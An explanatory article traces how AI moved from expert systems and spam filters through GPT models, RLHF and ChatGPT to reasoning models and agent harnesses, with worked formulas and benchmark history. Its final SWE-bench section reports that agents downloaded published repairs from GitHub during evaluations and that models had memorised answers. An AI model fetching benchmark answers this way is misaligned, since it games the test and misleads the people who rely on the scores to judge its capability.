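# From traditional to generative to agentic AI: is progress accelerating?

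## What do traditional, generative and agentic AI mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as diagnosing an illness, translating a letter or playing chess. Writers now sort AI systems into three types. Traditional AI systems are each built for a single task, generative AI models produce new text, code, images or sound, and agentic AI software pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Most people agree that these systems have improved a great deal since 2012, but they disagree about whether the improvement is speeding up, partly because they use terms loosely.

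### Systems for one task

One kind of traditional AI, the expert system, stores an expert's knowledge as if–then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts of a case. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a famous expert system, XCON, in 1978 for Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker whose customers ordered their VAX machines part by part. XCON took an order and produced a list of components that worked together. For example, a rule might add a cable if the order contained a disk drive but no cable for it. Each addition could trigger further rules, until there was nothing left to add. XCON grew to about 2,500 rules. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, and one estimate put the saving at $25 million a year.

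All of that knowledge concerned computer parts. MYCIN, an expert system that Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the early 1970s, identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended an antibiotic, with a dose based on the patient's body weight. Neither program could have done the other's work. Stanford researchers later removed MYCIN's medical rules and reused its inference engine, but every new subject still needed its own experts and rules. Getting those rules was slow, partly because experts sometimes disagreed, as the engineers McDermott consulted did about the best configuration.

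The other main kind of traditional system learns from labelled examples. In a spam filter, nobody has to write rules about what spam looks like. Users mark old messages as spam or legitimate, and the program counts how often each word turns up in each pile. POPFile, a free mail filter from 2002, did this with a method known as naive Bayes, which scores a new message as follows:

P(spam | words) ∝ P(spam) × P(word 1 | spam) × P(word 2 | spam) × …

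In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 labelled messages are spam. The word "winner" appears in 20% of the spam and 1% of the legitimate mail, while "invoice" appears in 5% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail. If a new message contains both words, its spam score is 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0040 and its legitimate score is 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0006, so the estimated probability of spam is 0.0040 / 0.0046, or about 87%. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent. This assumption is false and often makes the probabilities overconfident, but the filter only needs to get the label right.

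The program takes in a message and outputs one label from a fixed list. It cannot answer or summarise the message, and its word counts for spam do not help it tell an urgent message from a routine one. POPFile let users add other categories, such as work mail, but they had to sort examples for each. The same method can therefore be used for a new task, but the classifier has to be trained on new examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "narrow AI" for a system like this, designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones.

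### Generative and agentic AI

A generative model learns patterns from a very large body of data and produces new material that follows them. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind ChatGPT, takes in a stretch of text, computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and adds one of the likelier fragments to the end. It then repeats the calculation on the longer text. Since almost any written task can take the form of a text to continue, a single LLM can do many jobs, unlike a spam filter. It can translate, summarise, write code or draft a letter, depending on the instruction the user types. But it can also produce false statements in the same fluent style as true ones, an error that researchers call hallucination.

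An agentic system, or AI agent, is a generative model that runs in a loop. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines it this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model produces a plan and a request to use a tool, such as a database search. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next step. The loop ends when the model reaches its goal or a preset limit.

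### One complaint, three systems

Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say that the kettle she ordered twelve days ago arrived with a cracked lid and that she wants a refund.

A shop with traditional AI runs the message through a classifier trained on the shop's old, sorted mail. The classifier labels the message "refund request", which sends it to the right queue. A few hand-written rules may then mark the order as eligible if it is under 30 days old and the price is under £50. An employee still has to check the order, make the decision, write the reply and send the money.

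With a generative model, the same employee pastes in the message and the shop's returns policy and asks for a reply. She gets a polite draft that mentions the cracked lid and the 30-day rule. But the model in this set-up has no access to the order records, so if the customer has the date wrong, the draft will probably repeat the mistake. Even if the draft promises a refund, the employee still has to check the facts and make the payment.

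An agent starts with the message, a goal (settle the complaint within the returns policy) and a set of tools. It looks up the order, finds the delivery date, retrieves the policy, issues the refund, sends the reply and closes the ticket. If the record shows a third refund to the same customer this month, it can pass the case to a person. In *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, name customer support and programming as two especially promising uses of agents. They report that several companies now charge only for the cases their agents resolve, which suggests that those companies trust the results.

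Mistakes do more harm at each stage. A wrong label sends a message to the wrong desk, but an agent that misreads an order can pay out money by mistake and may then write a letter that states the error as fact. Schluntz and Zhang warn that agents have higher running costs and that their errors can compound from step to step. Businesses therefore often keep a person in the process. The typical workflow in *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agentic AI in small and medium-sized companies, includes a request for human approval before the system records the outcome.

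The three systems are closer to layers than to generations that each replaced the last. Developers train generative models by machine learning, the same broad family of methods that produced the spam filter, and an agent is a generative model plus a harness. Classifiers are still widely used on their own. For example, volunteers released a new version of SpamAssassin, a spam filter from 2001, in August 2025. Classifiers are also used inside the newer systems. Schluntz and Zhang recommend sorting customer queries before a language model handles them, and note that a traditional classifier can do the sorting. Agents can also include hand-written rules, such as a line of code that stops the agent after a set number of steps.

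### Where "agentic" begins

The word "agentic" has no agreed definition, and two published definitions differ widely. Anthropic's guide applies "agentic systems" to any arrangement of language models and tools, including one in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance. It reserves "agent" for those systems in which the model directs the process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses a much narrower definition. Its article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, on the findings of the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), describes agentic AI as several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it over extended periods with little supervision.

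The two definitions give different results for the kettle example. A fixed pipeline that classifies the message, drafts a reply and checks the draft is agentic by Anthropic's definition but falls outside the OECD's. The lone agent that issues the refund is also agentic by Anthropic's definition, but for the OECD it is an "AI agent" and not "agentic AI". The definition given earlier, a generative model in a loop with tools, includes the lone agent and excludes the fixed pipeline.

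The dispute over what counts as an agent is older than language models. Willison quotes a 1994 paper by Michael Wooldridge, who reported a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" was an embarrassment to the field. Willison also collected 211 definitions from readers. By September 2025 he thought engineers had more or less agreed that an agent runs tools in a loop, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) found no widely accepted definition and built on a proposal to treat being an agent as a matter of degree. Both may be right, since Willison was describing people who build with language models, and others use the word much more loosely. A few weeks later, he noted that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was telling journalists that an agent is "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legal and policy definitions, found no widely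 adopted, binding one. A claim that half of all firms "use agents" therefore means little unless we know what the firms counted as an agent.

### Basic vocabulary

A model is the program that turns an input into an output. A system is a model together with everything that makes it usable. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

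Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes its input, and training is the procedure that sets them. In the spam filter, the parameters are word frequencies, and training is little more than counting. A modern language model has billions of parameters and is trained on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is whatever comes next in it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Further training then fits the model to particular uses.

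Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 150-word complaint is roughly 200 tokens. Companies also charge by the token. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so inputting the complaint costs about a sixth of a cent.

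Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about two operations per parameter for each token to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment, which gives the factor of six. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³, operations. This figure excludes the computing that a model uses later to answer questions.

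A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A benchmark for a spam filter might be 1,000 labelled messages kept out of training, scored by the share the filter classifies correctly. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, models try to repair real faults in published software, and automated tests check each repair. A benchmark score does not reliably predict how useful a model will be at work, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap.

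The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date. The company in the lead often changes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, scoring 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On a fixed test with fixed scores, a chart of the frontier can only rise or stay level, because a worse model never replaces a better one. The chart also doesn't show progress on price, such as Meta's release that same week of Muse Ember, a model for repetitive work that costs $0.10 per million input tokens, an eightieth of Fable's price.

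### Timeline, 2012–2026

- 2012: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto win the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin with AlexNet, a classifier built as a neural network (layers of simple connected units whose connection strengths are the parameters).
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a system from Google DeepMind that plays only the board game Go, beats the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.
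- June 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind most later language models.
- June 2020: OpenAI opens access to GPT-3.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- September 2024: OpenAI previews o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.
- July 2025: OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser on the user's behalf. In the same month experimental models from Google and OpenAI solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.
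- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, says he personally believes that the company has reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, but leaves users to judge, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- 9–17 November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, Google releases Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counts 44 major models from these three companies and Meta in the year to 18 November.

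## How did ChatGPT and Copilot extend earlier methods?

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from 2021, and ChatGPT, from 2022, brought generative AI to a wide public, but the methods behind them are older. Like the spam filter, their models learn from examples and output probabilities. Most of the technical steps that led to them changed only one or two things about earlier methods.

### Word vectors

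The spam filter treats every word as a separate item, so its counts for "refund" don't help it classify emails that say "reimbursement". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method, now known as word2vec, that learns which words are alike with little computation. The program gives each word a vector, a list of up to several hundred numbers. In one version, it predicts a hidden word in a passage from the four words before it and the four after. An algorithm adjusts the vectors after each prediction, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.

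The vectors also capture some relations between words. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest remaining word is "queen". The method works less neatly than this famous example suggests, because the program excludes the three input words from its search, and in one comparison the version that did best on analogies of meaning got only 55% of them right.

Neural networks that predict words already existed. The Google team removed the layer that required the most computation, so the program could learn from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. The program needed no labeled data, an advantage the GPT models later shared.

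A word2vec vector is the same wherever the word occurs, so "light" has one vector for both "light bulb" and "light lunch". A second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), pointed out that such vectors ignore word order and that "Canada" and "Air" cannot easily be combined to get the airline. Word2vec lacked a way to adjust each word's vector to the words around it.

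### Attention and the transformer

At the time, the usual tool for processing whole sentences was the recurrent neural network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running summary. Information from an early word has to be preserved through every later update. The network also has to finish each word before starting the next, so it can't make full use of chips built to do thousands of calculations at once.

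Some translation systems had added a mechanism called attention, which lets a network draw directly on any word in the sentence. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept attention and dropped recurrence. Their network, the transformer, also kept word vectors and the standard output layer that turns scores into probabilities. The formula for attention is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

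For each token, the network computes three vectors, called a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V). To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token it may draw on, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, because large scores make training difficult. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of the values.

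If the scores for "its" in "The kettle has a crack in its lid" are 2 for "kettle", 1 for "crack" and 0 for "in", ignoring the other words, the softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new vector for "its" therefore consists mostly of information from "kettle". Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody has to write a rule about pronouns. The original transformer ran eight such calculations in parallel in each attention layer. It also added a signal for each token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order.

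The network can process all the tokens in a training passage at once instead of one after another. A mask hides the later tokens from each position, so one pass over 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 separate predictions to learn from. But the computation in each attention layer grows with the square of the text's length.

On English-to-German translation, the original transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. This was about two points above the best earlier system, and the transformer used less than a third of that system's training compute. But it was still traditional AI in the sense used here, since it did one task and learned it from 4.5 million matched pairs of sentences.

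### Next-token prediction

OpenAI's GPT models kept the transformer and replaced the matched pairs with ordinary text. Training reduces the model's prediction error, which researchers measure with a formula called the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

Here n is the number of predictions, Σ means "add up over all of them", and ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 1 for the correct token adds nothing to the loss, and a probability near 0 adds a lot. The table shows the calculation for "The kettle is broken" with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token and starting from "The".

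| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability early in training | −ln p | Probability later | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The kettle | is | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The kettle is | broken | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| **Loss (average)** | | | **2.76** | | **2.15** |

Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 16 means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. In the example, perplexity falls from about 16 to about 8.5. On a standard collection of news text, perplexity fell from 35.8 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 20.5 for GPT-3 in 2020.

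*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on GPT-2, gave the main argument for why this should teach a model more than how to write plausible prose. A classifier learns p(label | message) because its task is always the same. A general system must also take the task into account, so it needs to learn p(output | input, task). People can describe tasks in words, so a single text can contain the task, the input and the output. For example, a text might contain an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French version. The loss on the French part is the same loss a translation system would train on. A model with the lowest possible loss on all text would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the translations.

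Web pages contain many such exercises by accident. Radford and colleagues found a passage in their training data in which a man complains about the word "perfume" and says he prefers the French "parfum". To predict "parfum", a model has to translate a word. Elsewhere the next token may be the answer to a sum, the capital of Norway or the closing bracket in a program. The loss formula is the same for all of these predictions, even though they require different skills.

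The argument applies to a perfect model, and no real model is close to perfect. In Radford and colleagues' preliminary experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from direct supervision. Still, GPT-2's results gave the idea some support. On a reading comprehension test, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

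Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made few changes to GPT-2's design but raised the number of parameters from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. They trained the model mainly on filtered web text, with smaller amounts from books and Wikipedia. They wanted to know whether a larger model would be better at picking up a task from its prompt, the text a user types in.

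Suppose someone wants to sort customer messages into "urgent" and "routine". With the spam filter's method, she would need hundreds of labelled messages and a new round of training. With GPT-3, she could type ten messages, each followed by its label, and then an eleventh without one. The model would most likely continue the text with a label for the eleventh. Its parameters don't change, because the examples are only part of the text it continues. This is called few-shot learning, and GPT-3's prompt usually had room for 10 to 100 examples.

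On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score was higher than those of systems trained specifically for the quiz that also had to answer from memory. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The improvement with several examples was probably because they showed that the answer had to be exactly one word.

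Models trained for a specific task still beat GPT-3 on some tests. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, GPT-3 scored 29.9% with many examples in its prompt, while a much smaller model trained for the task scored 36.6%. GPT-3 also did poorly at judging whether one statement follows from another. Some of its scores may be too high, because a bug left some test material in the training data and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues judged the effect to be small on most tests and flagged the others. They also left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it met in training. The distinction makes little difference to most users, but it matters a lot for tasks that are really new.

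### Copilot

GPT-3 could write simple programs without being trained specifically to do so. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They took GPT models smaller than GPT-3, with up to 12 billion parameters, and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The models were still trained to predict the next token. The researchers also added tokens for runs of blank spaces, which are common in code, and this cut the number of tokens by about 30%.

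To test it, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the model must write the rest. Earlier tests had often compared a model's code with a reference solution, but two correct programs can look very different. HumanEval instead runs the code on an average of 7.7 automated tests per problem and counts it as correct only if it passes them all. The team wrote the problems by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published problems.

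Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, an open model with half as many parameters as Codex and some code in its training text, solved 11.4%, so size does not explain the difference. Most of the gain seems to have come from training on code. The team had expected Codex to benefit from GPT's knowledge of ordinary language, but a model trained from scratch eventually did just as well and only took longer to train.

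With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2% of them. The measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. To estimate it for one problem, the researchers generated n = 200 programs, counted the number c that passed, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k programs would include at least one of those:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

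C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of 200 programs is correct, pass@1 is 0.5%, but pass@100 is 50%, because a random sample of 100 programs has a 50% chance of including the correct one. A model can therefore score well on pass@100 even when almost all of its programs are wrong.

How much it helps to generate many programs depends on whether anyone can pick out a correct one. HumanEval provides tests for this, but a programmer halfway through writing a function usually has none. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, a version they had trained further on short, correct functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose from 100 attempts. When they instead chose the program with the highest average probability per token according to the model, it solved 44.5%. The single-attempt result is the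 better guide for an assistant that shows one suggestion at a time.

GitHub (2021) launched Copilot as a technical preview on 29 June 2021. It ran on a production version of Codex and suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. According to Visual Studio Magazine (2021), it began as a VS Code extension for a small group of testers and resembled the completion features that Microsoft's editors already had, so most of what was new was the model. The largest free model from Tabnine, then a leading completion tool, solved 2.6% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. Current models solve nearly all of it.

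### How OpenAI trained models to follow instructions

A model that only continues text is awkward to use. If someone types "Write a reply to this complaint", it may produce another instruction, because lists of exercises are common on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in GPT-3 with three stages of further training and the help of about 40 contractors. They called the result InstructGPT.

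First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The contractors wrote most of the prompts themselves, and some came from OpenAI's customers. Like the spam filter, the model learned from labelled examples, but each label was a whole answer and the examples covered many tasks.

Next came the reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Ranking is quicker than writing, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training lowers this loss on every pair:

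loss = −ln σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and the algorithm makes a larger correction.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, gets a score, and shifts towards what scored well. InstructGPT wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm made high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, optimising too hard for its scores can produce answers that score well but that people dislike. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the score when the model moved too far from the version trained on demonstrations. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),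 and earlier teams had already used it on simulated robots, Atari games and summaries.

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

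I would be careful about calling the small model more capable.

Its advantage was in doing what people asked, and it had no more parameters for storing facts than any other model of its size. OpenAI had hired a small group of judges, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, although a separate group that had produced no training data had similar preferences. The tuning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including one of French-to-English translation. Mixing some ordinary next-token training back in greatly reduced these losses but did not eliminate all of them.

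Those standard tests were a poor match for what customers wanted. Only 3.5% of the prompts in the ranking data were for classification, the task traditional language systems did best, while about 57% were for open-ended writing or ideas.

### How much of ChatGPT was new?

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and said it had trained the model with the InstructGPT method on slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year.

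The conversational data changed the model's behaviour. When OpenAI gave both models a prompt that assumed Columbus had come to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. But ChatGPT still gave false answers confidently, and it was often wordy, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers.

The people who built ChatGPT did not consider it a breakthrough. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," Liam Fedus of OpenAI said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a March 2023 oral history in MIT Technology Review. In the same article, his colleagues John Schulman and Jan Leike said that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models but not fundamentally more capable, and that programmers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. VentureBeat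 reported that OpenAI had also just released a sibling model for programmers, davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback. Davinci-003 drew far less public attention, which suggests that the model alone did not cause the excitement about ChatGPT.

Access changed much more. Before ChatGPT, people mostly reached OpenAI's language models through a paid service for programmers. ChatGPT was free to anyone with an account, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted. Users could correct it or ask a follow-up question in plain language. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million users, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

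Still, free access to a language model was not enough. Shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Meta had withdrawn its public model, Galactica, after it generated false research. techyes (2024) lists that failure among the reasons some OpenAI staff thought ChatGPT was risky and wanted to wait for something more polished. A free chat version of the original GPT-3 would probably have disappointed people too, given how often contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's.

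The underlying models had also improved since 2020. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists OpenAI's later code model, code-davinci-002, as solving 47.0% of HumanEval with one attempt, compared with 28.8% for the original Codex. But code-davinci-002 was available months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's launch owed much more to capability gains from the previous two years than to any new gain in November 2022.

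Unlike the first ChatGPT, today's assistants can search the web, run code and carry out long tasks with tools, and many have had further training to reason step by step before they answer. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is a misleading starting point for judging whether progress is accelerating. Public attention jumped within weeks, but the technical gains behind ChatGPT had built up over several years, so dating them all to the launch would wrongly suggest a sudden leap in capability.

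## What do agentic systems add?

Developers have made two main additions since the first ChatGPT. They trained models to work through a problem before answering, and they built harnesses that give the models tools and memory and run them in a loop. Either addition can raise a score, and so can spending more on each task, so it is hard to say what has improved.

### Training on answers a program can check

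The reward model in RLHF only approximates what people want. A maths problem with a known answer doesn't need a reward model, because a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with the right one. For a programming problem, the code can run tests on the program the model writes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describes it as an improvement on RLHF because it needs no human feedback.

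The first prominent model of this kind was OpenAI's o1, from September 2024. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek set out its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In one training step, the model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each, with the working first and the final answer after it. A program marks the final answers. The algorithm then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

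advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right answers, including the working, slightly more likely and those in the wrong answers slightly less likely. If only one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

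DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps on an experimental model, R1-Zero, and skipped the usual stage of imitating human demonstrations. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, with more checking and more fresh starts. DeepSeek did not reward length, so longer answers presumably became more common because they were right more often. But R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at ordinary writing. DeepSeek addressed these problems with further training before releasing R1.

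Writing out more steps helps partly because a transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. A model that must give 47 × 36 immediately can do very little computation first. If it first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, attention lets the later tokens use both results, and the model only has to add them. Writing out the steps also gives the model a chance to correct a mistake before it answers.

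OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that, with one attempt per problem, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems and o1 solved 74%. o1 reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. The last two gains came from using more computing with the same model. OpenAI's charts also show accuracy rising as the model does more reasoning, but the scale for computing is logarithmic, so each further gain takes several times as much computing as the one before.

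These gains are strongest where a program can check the answer. Human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks. A year later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers of all major general-purpose models now used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. They found the most striking results in fields where answers are easy to check, and noted that the gains had come largely without bigger training runs.

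### The software around the model

A harness can be very small. One called mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line, and stops when the record of the work no longer fits in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 model, add lengthy standing instructions and prompt the model to keep to-do lists. They can also compact the record by having the model write a summary of the work so far and continue from that.

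Some harnesses let one agent delegate to others. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the AI-testing non-profit METR describes how the main agent in Claude Code can start subagents to search code or plan next steps. A subagent begins with an empty context window and returns only its findings, so the main agent's record stays short. In Triframe, one of METR's own harnesses, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several agents propose actions, and others rate them. The harness carries out only the highest-rated action.

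The loop matters most when the first attempt is wrong. Suppose that a shop allows refunds for 30 days. A customer who ordered a kettle on 1 June asked for a refund on 1 July, and the website refused. An agent might fix the bug like this:

1. It searches the shop's code for "refund", opens the file with the returns rule, and finds that an order qualifies if its age is less than 30.
2. It runs the existing tests, which all pass, so none of them covers this case. It writes a new test with the customer's details: an order at 9:00 on 1 June and a request at 14:00 on 1 July. The test fails, which reproduces the bug.
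3. It changes "less than 30" to "30 or less" and runs the test again. The test still fails, and the error message gives the order's age as 30.21.
4. It opens the function that calculates the age and finds that the function counts hours and divides by 24, which makes the customer five hours late. It changes the function to count calendar days.
5. It runs all the tests again. They pass, and the loop ends.

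A chat model without tools would have stopped much earlier. Given only the complaint, it could list likely causes. If a programmer had pasted in the file with the returns rule, the model would probably have made the change in step 3, explained it convincingly and finished. A reasoning model might have raised the problem of the extra hours, but this would have remained a guess until somebody ran the code. The programmer could run the test herself and paste the error back into the chat, but she would then be doing by hand what the harness does automatically.

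### SWE-bench and its audits

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this kind of repair into a benchmark. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The model gets the issue and the code from before the repair, but not the tests, and must produce a change that passes them. The code averages 438,000 lines, and the typical human repair touched 33 lines.

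In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. A keyword search picked some files, and the model wrote one change without running anything, so there was no loop. The search often missed the right files, but even when given exactly the files that the human had edited, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8%. With the keyword search, more than half of its changes were too badly formed for the software to apply to the code. An agent would have received an error message and could have tried again.

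OpenAI then had experienced engineers remove faulty tasks, and in August 2024 it published a 500-task version, SWE-bench Verified. Most of the tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks in the best open-source harness of the time. By early 2026, the best score had reached 80.9%. Later that year, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on 492 of the tasks, and it resolved about 93% of them, calculated from the paper's counts.

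By then OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the issue for some tasks, so the models had evidently seen some of the answers in training.

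The two faults make a high score hard to interpret. If 59.4% of 138 tasks are faulty, that is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that failed all of them could score at most 84%, yet Opus 5.5 scored about 93%. It could not have downloaded the answers, because Liu and Han had cut off internet access after 71% of their early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub. The model may have guessed correctly on some of the faulty tasks or memorised the repairs, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

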